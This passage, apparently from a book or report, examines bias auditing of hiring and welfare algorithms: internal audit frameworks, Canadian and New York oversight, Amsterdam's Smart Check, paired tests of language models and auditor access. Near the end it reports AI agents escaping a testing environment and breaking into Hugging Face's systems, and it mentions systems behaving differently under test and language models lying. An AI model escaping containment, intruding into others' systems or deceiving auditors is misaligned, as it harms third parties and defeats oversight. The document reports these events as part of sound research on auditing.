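
Much of this practice goes back to the framework for internal audits that Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, published in 2020. They wanted a team of employees, separate from the people building a product, to check it against the company's declared principles before launch. They drew on the aerospace and medical device industries, where engineers have to document each stage of a design. They describe the work as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", which was hard to promote in an industry that releases software quickly.

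The audit has five stages. In the first, scoping, the auditors establish what the system is for, whom it could harm and which principles apply, and they write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. They do little work on the system itself at this stage. In the second, mapping, they find out who built which part, interview the engineers and begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each.

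During artifact collection, the auditors use a checklist to gather the datasheets, model cards and design documents, and can make the product team write any that are missing. They then test the product with inputs designed to provoke the failures already listed, and rank each risk by likelihood and severity. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles, agree on a repair plan with the engineers and put everything in a file from which someone could later reconstruct the main decisions. Managers then decide whether to launch, change or abandon the product.

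Raji and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company and its two clients. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The audit finds that it would fail for people who show emotion differently, such as some autistic people, and the company retrains the model and makes the feature optional. The other client wants software to screen reports of child abuse. A mistake there can separate a family or leave a child in danger, and the company may have to cancel the project.

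The examples are hypothetical, so they show how to run an audit but provide no evidence that audits reduce bias. The framework also sets no numerical threshold for how close to parity a model has to be. Raji and colleagues say only that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. Without one, two honest audit teams could reach opposite verdicts on the same tool.

### Standards for the process

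Two widely used documents turn such practices into general requirements. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, groups the work under four headings. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, and "map" covers the setting in which people will use a system and whom it affects. "Measure" includes evaluating bias and documenting the results, and "manage" means deciding which risks to act on, including whether to go ahead at all.

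ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for an organisation's "AI management system". The organisation must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong. Unlike the NIST framework, it is designed for certification, so a company can hire an outside body to confirm that it meets the standard.

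Neither document sets a maximum disparity. A vendor could decide to accept any impact ratio above 0.6, test every model against that limit, file the results and review the policy each year. It might well earn a certificate, even if its tools rejected one group far more often than another. The certificate covers how the company manages its systems, and the certifier need not measure how each hiring tool treats applicants. For an employer, the certificate is some evidence that the vendor has people whose job is to look for problems, but it doesn't prove that a tool is fair.

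### Canada's scored assessment

Canada's federal government has gone further than most by requiring departments to assess their own systems and attaching consequences to the score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make administrative decisions about people, or assessments related to such decisions. Before using one, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The directive took effect in April 2019, and existing systems had until June 24, 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting the NIST framework to Canada.

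The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The risk answers add up to a raw score of at most 169 points, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Of these points, 55 concern the data and 52 concern the likely effects on people's rights, health or finances. The safeguards are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points may deduct 15% from its raw score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%.

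For example, a system with a raw score of 90, or 53%, is at Level III, "high impact". If it has 62 safeguard points, the department can deduct 15%, which lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, and puts the system at Level II. With 61 points, the department can't deduct anything.

The level determines what the department must do next. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), every system must be tested for bias before it is used, and from Level II upwards the department must also publish a peer review. The reviewers can be academics or researchers at non-governmental organisations, but Public Services and Procurement Canada also lists contractors with relevant expertise, and the department may be paying them.

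Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design and again before launch, which is sensible because the early answers can still change the project. But departments score themselves, and staff who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but it seems perverse for questions about risk, because a department can lower its score by not finding out the answer.

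One completed form covers Knockri, software that scores recorded job interviews. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which maintains the questionnaire and oversees compliance with the directive, wanted to try the software. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, based on an older version of the questionnaire, lists a raw score of 33 for Knockri. The deduction reduced it to 28, which is Level I, "little to no impact". At that level the rules required no peer review and no notice to candidates, and they allowed decisions without direct human involvement.

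The department wrote on the form that "issues of algorithmic bias are of minimal concern". Its evidence that the tool worked equally well across groups was Knockri's own research. The department planned to compare scores between groups during the pilot, but only where "technically feasible". It also planned to review every candidate regardless of score and to let candidates choose an in-person interview, so a low rating for this pilot is defensible. The weakness is that the same department wanted the tool, filled in the form and supervised the rules.

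Publication is meant to compensate for this by letting outsiders check the answers. The law professor Teresa Scassa wrote in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments are supposed to be on the government's open data portal "(and some are)". In November 2025, Canada also released a register of 409 federal AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry and found that the register describes what the systems can do but includes little about the staff who operate them, their training or how they handle uncertain results. Someone rejected by one of these systems would learn from the register that the system exists, but not much about how to contest the decision.

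### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam followed the recommended steps about as thoroughly as any public body on record for Smart Check, a model that screened welfare applications. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find a higher share of real problems and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide. When the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city handed them over immediately.

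Smart Check used a type of model whose workings people can inspect. Its 15 variables did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background. An application with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city trained the model on its own past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

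Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The tests revealed a strong bias against people with a migration background. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
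| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model was biased against Dutch applicants. As in the COMPAS dispute, the measures conflicted and the city had to choose between them. It chose the one in the second row because wrongful investigations do harm, and it wanted that harm to fall evenly on all groups. The false positive rate would have served this reasonable aim better, because it counts only people who had given no cause for investigation. Non-Dutch applicants were 70% worse off by that rate, compared with about 30% by the city's measure.

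Caseworkers were also biased, wrongly investigating women more often than men and non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones. The original model would therefore have introduced a bias that the old process did not have.

The city then reweighted the training data much as in the call-centre example, using Western and non-Western nationality as the groups. Before the correction, non-Western applicants had been almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged. Afterwards the two groups were wrongly flagged at nearly equal rates. Other gaps grew, including the gap in the share of flags that were wrong and the gap between full-time parents and everyone else. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. That is too strong, because a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, though reweighting doesn't make a model more accurate.

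From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also failed at its main task, as investigations increased while the chance that one would find something barely changed. In late November 2023, the city announced that it was shelving the project.

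A threshold set too low probably caused the excess investigations, and the city could have raised it. Nobody has fully explained the reversed bias. Some of it may be chance, because the pilot covered only three months of applications. The reversal is also harder to interpret because the city completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left no comparison group. When the city later reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not fully reproduce its own results, despite all the documentation.

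One reading is that responsible development failed. A wealthy city with good intentions spent years on the problem and produced a model that was neither fair nor useful. Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness, argues more generally in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible, partly because people can establish it only after it has occurred. Weerts would rather address its deeper causes than optimise a model afterwards.

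The other reading is that the process worked, because the city measured the results and stopped. Toeslagen ran its risk model for more than six years. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said that it had never audited its model for bias. Stopping after three months is a good result by comparison, although the city wrongly investigated people during that time.

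The second reading is more convincing about the testing than about the correction. The trial without consequences revealed a bias before it could hurt anyone, and the pilot revealed one that the correction had missed or created. But Amsterdam's final decision was easy because the model was also failing to save work. Sticking to its principles would have been much harder for the city if the biased model had halved the number of investigations.

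### Whether institutions follow their own policies

Most organisations are less diligent than Amsterdam, judging by audits from New York. In 2025 the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, audited the state's AI policy and its use in four agencies. The eight-page policy had two sentences on managing bias. According to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*, none of the four agencies had periodically checked that their AI was accurate and free of bias. The prison department used AI to monitor inmates' phone calls under a contract that did not address bias. The Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial recognition software from the policy, though the state's technology office disagreed.

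DiNapoli's main complaint was that the policy let agencies decide for themselves what responsible use was, according to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025). The state revised the policy and collected its first inventory of AI systems, but *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) found that only 13 of about 100 agencies reported any that directly affect the public. The inventory omitted the facial recognition software. The Labor Department did list Eightfold, a hiring platform that faces a lawsuit over its screening of applicants, and said it had completed a risk assessment. When a senator asked how the technology office was managing such risks, its director replied that the agencies "are responsible for taking the risk". A revision in June 2026 dropped a provision that would have had some agencies, including the Labor Department,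 assess risks jointly with the technology office.

New York City has been slow as well. In August 2026, a follow-up to the comptroller's 2023 audit found that the city had only partially implemented each of the audit's three recommendations. The city's technology office had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools or its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias, Smart Cities Dive reported. The office had written in its *AI Action Plan Progress Report Year 2* (2025) that it expected to publish new policies "imminently", but six months later it was still developing its process for assessing risks. Agencies took part in the assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis", according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of algorithmic tools, and a new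 law requires it to create an office that will evaluate them and handle public complaints.

These audits found missing checks, not biased decisions. Some of the tools may be fair, but without those checks the agencies cannot know.

### Whether self-assessment can work without outside pressure

One objection to all these practices is that the people checking a system work for the organisation that wants to use it. They may want it to succeed, and nobody outside will notice if they choose a lenient measure or skip a step. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the teams they audit and that an audit can turn into reputation management. Even an honest assessment may have no effect. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) consider the most important question about such assessments to be how organisations respond to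 the evidence.

In defence of internal audits, Raji and colleagues point out that external auditors typically test a finished product by its outputs, after it has affected people, and have no access to the training data or earlier versions. Only insiders can change what a system is meant to predict while the project is still a proposal, or cancel the project before the organisation has spent much on it.

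This is a good argument for having internal checks, but not for relying on them. Toeslagen's staff had complete access to their model and kept citizenship in it for years, and New York's agencies could have reviewed their systems at any time, but neither had a reason to look. Amsterdam had unusually strong reasons, because the city was building Smart Check in the years after the childcare benefits scandal, and journalists already had its code when the pilot began.

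## Audits by outsiders: methods, results and the access they need

Outside auditors have no product to launch, which removes the main weakness of self-assessment, but they usually see far less of the system than its makers do. Researchers, journalists and regulators have developed several ways to test for bias, and their choice of method depends largely on what they can access.

### Paired tests

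In a paired test, the auditor submits two applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as the name, and checks whether the answers differ. Economists used the method on human employers long before anyone used it on software. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented résumés in response to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

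Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are much cheaper to test this way. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 of them. They took 6,006 real American postings for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. They submitted each candidate separately and used a setting that makes the model give its most likely answer every time, so that random variation would not be mistaken for bias.

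GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. In 953 pairs it said yes only to the White-named candidate, and in 443 only to the Black-named one. The gap in callback rates is therefore

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

The z-test for selection rates assumes two separate groups of applicants, so it doesn't suit matched pairs. McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the answers differ. If names made no difference, each of those 1,396 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b and c as the two counts, the test statistic is

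χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = 509² ÷ 1,396 = 186

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The standard error of the gap, with n as the number of pairs, is

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] ÷ n = 0.155 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, is 1.82 to 2.43 points. Gao and colleagues got the same interval with a method that allows for similarities among the four pairs from the same posting.

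Small tests can easily miss a gap of this size. With 200 pairs, an auditor would expect about 12 to differ, perhaps 8 one way and 4 the other. The statistic would then be 0.75, which is far from statistically significant.

Because the candidates in a pair differ only in the signal being tested, a difference in their outcomes is strong evidence that the signal changed the decision. For the same reason, a paired test cannot detect a neutral criterion that hurts one group more. If a model penalises gaps in employment, it penalises both candidates in a pair equally, and the test shows no difference even if most real applicants with gaps are mothers. Paired tests are therefore much better at detecting disparate treatment than disparate impact.

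*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) applies a similar idea to real people's records. The auditor scores each person twice, once as they are and once with the protected traits and their known proxies set to the values of the favoured group. A decision that changes is suspect. The method needs only two queries per person and produces a list of cases for a human to review. In a test on American census records, reviewing the top 5% of decisions on that list found 55% of the people the model had harmed. Barach defines harm by the same rescoring that produces the list, so this result is weaker evidence for the method than one based on an independent measure of harm. The method also misses any proxy the auditor hasn't thought of, and correcting the flagged decisions did not bring selection rates within the four-fifths rule.

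### Simulated users, obtained records and company data

Some systems, such as a site that decides which job advertisements each person sees, have no application form to test. An auditor can then create simulated users, accounts that differ in one trait, run the same script of searches and clicks on each, and record what each is shown. Scripted accounts don't behave quite like people. The news organisation The Markup instead asked volunteers to share what Facebook showed them, and used the data to investigate discriminatory advertising (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024, *AI auditing*). Donated data are more realistic, but volunteers may not resemble other users.

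Auditors can also analyse records of past decisions. They request the scores and decisions, often under a public records law, match them to later outcomes if they can, and compare the results across groups. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS is the best-known example. Because this method examines real decisions, it can find a disparate impact that a paired test would miss. But auditors can only use what the agency chose to record, and private employers generally have no duty to answer such requests.

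In a cooperative audit, the company hands over code, models or applicant data under an agreement. Both outside studies of pymetrics worked this way. The auditor can get access to nearly everything the developer has, but the company can limit which questions the auditor asks.

### Gender Shades and what the companies did next

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the audit that did most to establish the field, examined software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that testing on the usual photographs missed errors. In two standard collections, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so a system could fail badly on darker skin and still score well on average.

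The researchers assembled their own set of photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale. The researchers ran the photographs through commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ and calculated the error rate for each combination of gender and skin type. The highest error rate for any system was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

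The researchers borrowed a practice from computer security, where people who find a flaw warn the company before they tell the public. In December 2017 they sent the three companies the results in a paper that didn't name them, and in February 2018 they published it with the names. All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. For the original three, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups had shrunk:

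| | Gap in error rates, May 2017 | Gap in error rates, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. At Amazon and Kairos, they were still 31.4% and 22.5%.

This is some of the best evidence that an audit with no legal force can change products, though it doesn't quite prove that naming the companies caused the improvement. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved too, and Kairos had publicly discussed the first audit, so it knew about the problem. Still, the new releases came quickly and the gains were large for exactly the group that Buolamwini and Gebru had highlighted, so their work very likely had an influence.

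Face analysis was also an unusually easy case. The companies sold access to anyone, so the auditors could test the products as ordinary customers. They could check whether the products classified each photograph correctly, and improving accuracy for darker-skinned women did not make the products worse for other groups. None of this is generally true of hiring software.

### Language models as recruiters

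Recent audits of language models have produced conflicting results, even about which groups the models favour. In tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by more than the 1.6-point gap that economists had found among large American employers. Of the 13 newer models tested, nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no significant difference. Seven of those nine results remain significant after correction for the number of models tested.

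Gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve newer models with results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points (Claude 3 Haiku). Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models first overshot and later moved closer to neutrality. That is plausible, but the evidence for a change between generations is weak because only one model in the study dates from before 2024. The researchers also did not test the training itself.

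In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a bias towards men in the salaries that AI models estimated from résumés. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made twelve versions of each, for two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models read every version, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior human resources expert, and estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short assessment. The average salary estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 1.0% and 2.8%.

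These versions differed in wording as well as names. The male ones used words like "decisive" and "technical lead", while the female ones used "empathetic" and "people manager". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions of 300 résumés the same wording, the male name, title and pronouns alone raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the senior expert. The male-coded wording raised it in every case. Much of the gap therefore came from the wording, which an employer might defend as relevant to the job. Favouring the male-coded wording could still disadvantage women if people describe equally qualified women and men in these different terms.

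The race results depend on whether the models detected the signal. In a check on 504 versions, models identified the intended group at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates, but only 48% of the time for Native American candidates and 8% for White candidates. A paired test may therefore find no difference only because the signal was too weak.

The two studies tested models from some of the same companies. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women by 2.1 points in the callback test, while the DeepSeek model in the salary test gave men higher estimates. The versions may differ, so the results are not directly comparable. Even so, an employer who read only the callback results could wrongly conclude that the same model was safe for setting pay.

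In a third audit, *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how models act when they stand in for people. They had GPT-5.4 play invented people of different races, genders and political views, 20 for each group, and choose between two reasonable actions in everyday situations. In 20 situations that offered a formal and an informal way to communicate, the model chose the formal one 40% of the time when playing Native American or Pacific Islander characters and 57% of the time when playing White, Black or Asian ones. An AI agent that dealt with employers on someone's behalf could do harm by acting on such assumptions, for example by texting a manager when it should have used the official form.

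Alexander and colleagues found 506 significant disparities among 804 combinations of an activity with race, gender or politics. They were looking for disparities and wrote up to three new scenarios when the first showed none, so the total is not an estimate of how common such bias is. Chance can't account for most of the disparities, however, because four attempts at the 5% level would produce a significant result in at most about 19% of combinations, and 63% had one.

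### Why a model's result may not carry over to a product

Employers rarely use language models the way these researchers did. Gao and colleagues gave the models a job title and a short structured profile, asked for a one-word answer, and turned off the step-by-step reasoning that newer models can do first. A commercial product might supply the full job description, ask for a score from 1 to 100 and combine it with the results of a typing test.

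The wording and context of a prompt can matter more than the model. Keita and colleagues cite An and others, who found that acceptance rates shifted across 820 wordings of the same hiring request. They also cite Karvonen and Marks, who found in 2025 that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

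The other components of a hiring system can add to a disparity or remove it. Suppose a filter for minimum qualifications advances 80% of one group and 68% of another, an impact ratio of 0.85. A ranking model then advances 50% and 43% of those who remain, a ratio of 0.86. Each component passes the four-fifths rule, so each vendor can show a clean audit. But together they advance 40% of the first group and 29% of the second, a ratio of 0.73, which fails the rule. If the employer's software instead deletes names before the model reads the résumés, the model's preference for certain names does no harm, although the model may still respond to proxies.

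Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend auditing the whole system as the employer has set it up. It is often unclear what that system includes, so an auditor has to decide whether to count the parser, the filter and the cut-off, or only the ranking model. Job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed may hold applicant data that the audit needs, and they have no obligation to share it. Vendors also update their components and employers adjust their cut-offs, so a result from January may not describe what applicants face in June.

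An audit of a model alone is most useful as a warning. If the model treats matched candidates differently in a simple test, employers have good reason to check whether their own system does too. A test that finds no difference is much less informative about how their system behaves.

### Which audits lead to consequences

Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers on auditing from 2018 to 2022 and compared them with selected audits by journalists, civil society groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. Most academic audits had no clear effect on the systems they examined. Researchers usually measured a problem, published the result and made no specific demand. Of the abstracts for papers that audited a product, model or algorithm, 32.5% mentioned some form of "bias" and only 14% mentioned "accountability".

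Journalists got the most results in this comparison. Their investigations contributed to a US Justice Department settlement that required Facebook to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements. They also helped end the use of a liver transplant allocation algorithm that had favoured wealthy urban patients. Civil society groups often went to court. The American Civil Liberties Union obtained an injunction against algorithmic welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho, and the British legal group Foxglove stopped a Home Office algorithm that sorted visa applicants.

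Birhane and colleagues conclude that the quality of the measurement matters less than the circumstances of the audit. The successful audits usually named a particular system, asked for a particular change, and reached someone who could force it, such as a court, a regulator or an embarrassed customer. It mattered less whether the auditor worked inside or outside the company, or before or after the system's release. Insiders see more but may struggle to persuade managers or publish their findings. Outsiders can publish, but companies can ignore them, dispute their methods or retaliate.

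The comparison probably exaggerates the success of journalists and campaigners. Birhane and colleagues chose prominent organisations in those fields but searched academic papers systematically, so they counted academia's failures more thoroughly than anyone else's. Journalists also tend to pick the most outrageous cases, where change may be easier to achieve. The explanation is still convincing, because it fits the four steps that prevention requires. Most academic audits complete only the first step, detecting a disparity.

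An audit can make matters worse if a company uses a weak or irrelevant one to make a system look trustworthy, a practice known as audit washing. HireVue, which sells software for video interviews, commissioned the consultancy ORCAA to audit its assessments and decided what the audit would cover. Critics said that the audit was too general to support any specific demand, and that HireVue then misrepresented its findings. HireVue stopped analysing applicants' faces only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

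### How much access an auditor needs

An auditor with black-box access can submit inputs and see outputs. A company can also reveal the numerical scores behind each decision, or the activations, which are the intermediate values a neural network calculates between input and output. The fullest access includes the model's parameters, its training data and the people who built it.

Casper and others argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. The auditor learns only about the inputs tried, so a fault that affects only applicants with both a foreign degree and a career break could escape thousands of tests. Outputs also reveal little about the cause of a fault, which a company needs to know to decide whether to change the target, the training data or a proxy. The auditor also has to trust that the answers come from the system that applicants face, and an audited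 company can supply misleading evidence. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) compares this to Volkswagen's cars, which ran differently during emissions tests.

The benefit of more access seems to depend on what the auditor wants to find out. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports experiments that varied how much of a model the auditor could see, how many queries they could make, and how large a neural network they could use to analyse the answers.

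For the first experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data to have demographic parity gaps of different sizes. They trained the simulated auditor on 1,155 of these classifiers, giving it each one's true gap, and then tested it on 253 that were not used in its training. They gave it between 4 and 100 queries at a time.

More queries and more computing improved the estimate most. With a reasonably large analysis network, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger network reduced it by 2 to 10 points. Seeing inside the classifiers improved the estimate by only 1 to 3 points.

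The gap between two groups is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to measure it. Suppose a hiring model advances about half of each group. An auditor who tests 50 people from each group and compares the rates will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. With 5,000 from each group, the typical error is about 1 point. Halving the error takes four times as many people, whether or not the auditor can see the model's internals.

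The second experiment tested whether an auditor could tell if a developer had altered the responses. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers and replaced some of their responses with responses to different inputs. They measured success by how often the auditor rated an altered response as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.50.

When the auditor saw only the final predictions, the auditor's score stayed at about 0.50, no matter how many queries or how much computing it had. Seeing the classifier's numerical score added 0.08 on average. Seeing the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and seeing the one nearest the input added a further 0.05. Nothing worked without this additional access, but even with all of it the auditor averaged only about 0.69 and still made many mistakes.

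Both experiments differ greatly from a real hiring system. The classifiers took five numbers as input, whereas a recruiting model may read several pages of text. The auditor also practised on more than a thousand similar models with known answers, which no real auditor has. It failed when given only predictions, partly because the design made it judge each response from a model it did not know. A real auditor could compare a vendor's answers with the decisions applicants received. In another experiment, on detecting lies by four large language models, an auditor with full access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds, so good results in one setting may not transfer to another.

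The first finding is more likely than the second to hold for hiring tools, because it follows from how averages work. It suggests that a regulator measuring selection rates should insist on plenty of applicant data before arguing about the model's internals. Deeper access matters more when the auditor needs to explain a disparity or has reason to doubt the company's honesty.

### Trade secrets, privacy and ways around them

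Developers object that access exposes their trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues point out that even black-box access carries some risk, because people have used ordinary queries to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data and train cheaper imitations. Applicant records are also personal, and a bias audit needs some of the most sensitive facts in them, such as race and disability. Disclosing these records could break data protection law or a contract.

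Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to deny auditors access for bias audits than companies suggest, because measuring a disparity depends far more on a system's outputs than on its parameters. The privacy objection is harder to answer, because auditors can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to each one.

One response to both is secure access, in which auditors work on the company's premises or computers, cannot take data away, and let the company remove confidential details before publication. What auditors can learn then depends largely on the terms of access. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices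 for a total of six days. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues.

The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, gives its scope as June 26 to July 13, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. OpenAI could also redact information that was not public, though Wijk and colleagues wrote that, apart from exceptions they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigators may well have answered their seven questions correctly, but readers cannot learn from those answers what other questions would have revealed.

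Testing a product with invented users without the company's permission can breach its terms of service. In the United States, it may also expose researchers to claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. Some researchers propose a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith testing from lawsuits and account bans. This would make paired tests and simulated users less risky, but it would not give researchers access to a vendor's applicant records.

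Cryptography may let a company prove a result without showing how it got there. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe the statement as a calculation:

C(x, w) = y

In a hiring audit, x could be a public set of test applicants and w the model's secret parameters. C would run the model on each applicant and compute the impact ratio, y. The company first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its model, which commits it to those parameters without disclosing them. It then performs the calculation and produces a proof, which anyone can use to check that the model with that fingerprint gives that ratio on those applicants.

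Scaramuzza and colleagues describe two working systems. ZKAudit proves facts about a model's training and data without revealing either, and a system by Toreini and others verifies fairness measures on a public board for more than a thousand participants. Full proofs take a lot of computing, so Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend them for occasional audits on request. For a system that makes decisions continuously, a company could produce proofs for a random sample of decisions, which takes less computing but gives only a statistical guarantee. It could also run the model on special hardware that verifies the software inside it, but the auditor would then have to trust the hardware.

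A proof shows only that the company did the agreed calculation correctly. It doesn't show that the test applicants resemble the real ones, that the employer uses the model with that fingerprint, or that the impact ratio was the right thing to measure. The tests that pymetrics ran before releasing its models would probably have passed such a check, despite the adverse impact that appeared later.

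## New York City's mandatory bias audit

Outside auditors can usually see a company's data only if the company agrees. New York City tried to change this for hiring software with Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

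The law does not set a passing score. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an official FAQ, employers don't have to take any specific action because of an audit's results. If an audit finds that a tool advances Black women at a third the rate of White men, the employer can publish that ratio and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. The employer might still be breaking anti-discrimination law, which other agencies and the courts enforce.

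### Which tools count, and who decides

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output about a candidate, such as a score or a recommendation. The output must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Rules from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) define that phrase narrowly. The employer must rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions.

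Suppose the call centre combines its software's score with a typing test and an interview. The law applies if the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, but not if each counts for a third, because the score then no longer outweighs the others. The software is the same in both cases, and its effect on applicants is nearly the same.

Other exclusions follow from the definitions. A tool whose developers set every weight by hand falls outside the law, even if they chose discriminatory weights on purpose. The law also excludes software that searches for promising people who have not yet applied. It covers only jobs linked to an office in the city.

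Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition. They don't have to tell the city what they decided or why, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules and found that this was the main dispute. Civil society groups repeatedly asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the test, as industry wanted. Groves and colleagues also interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Those who knew how the law was drafted said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow it.

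### What the auditor calculates

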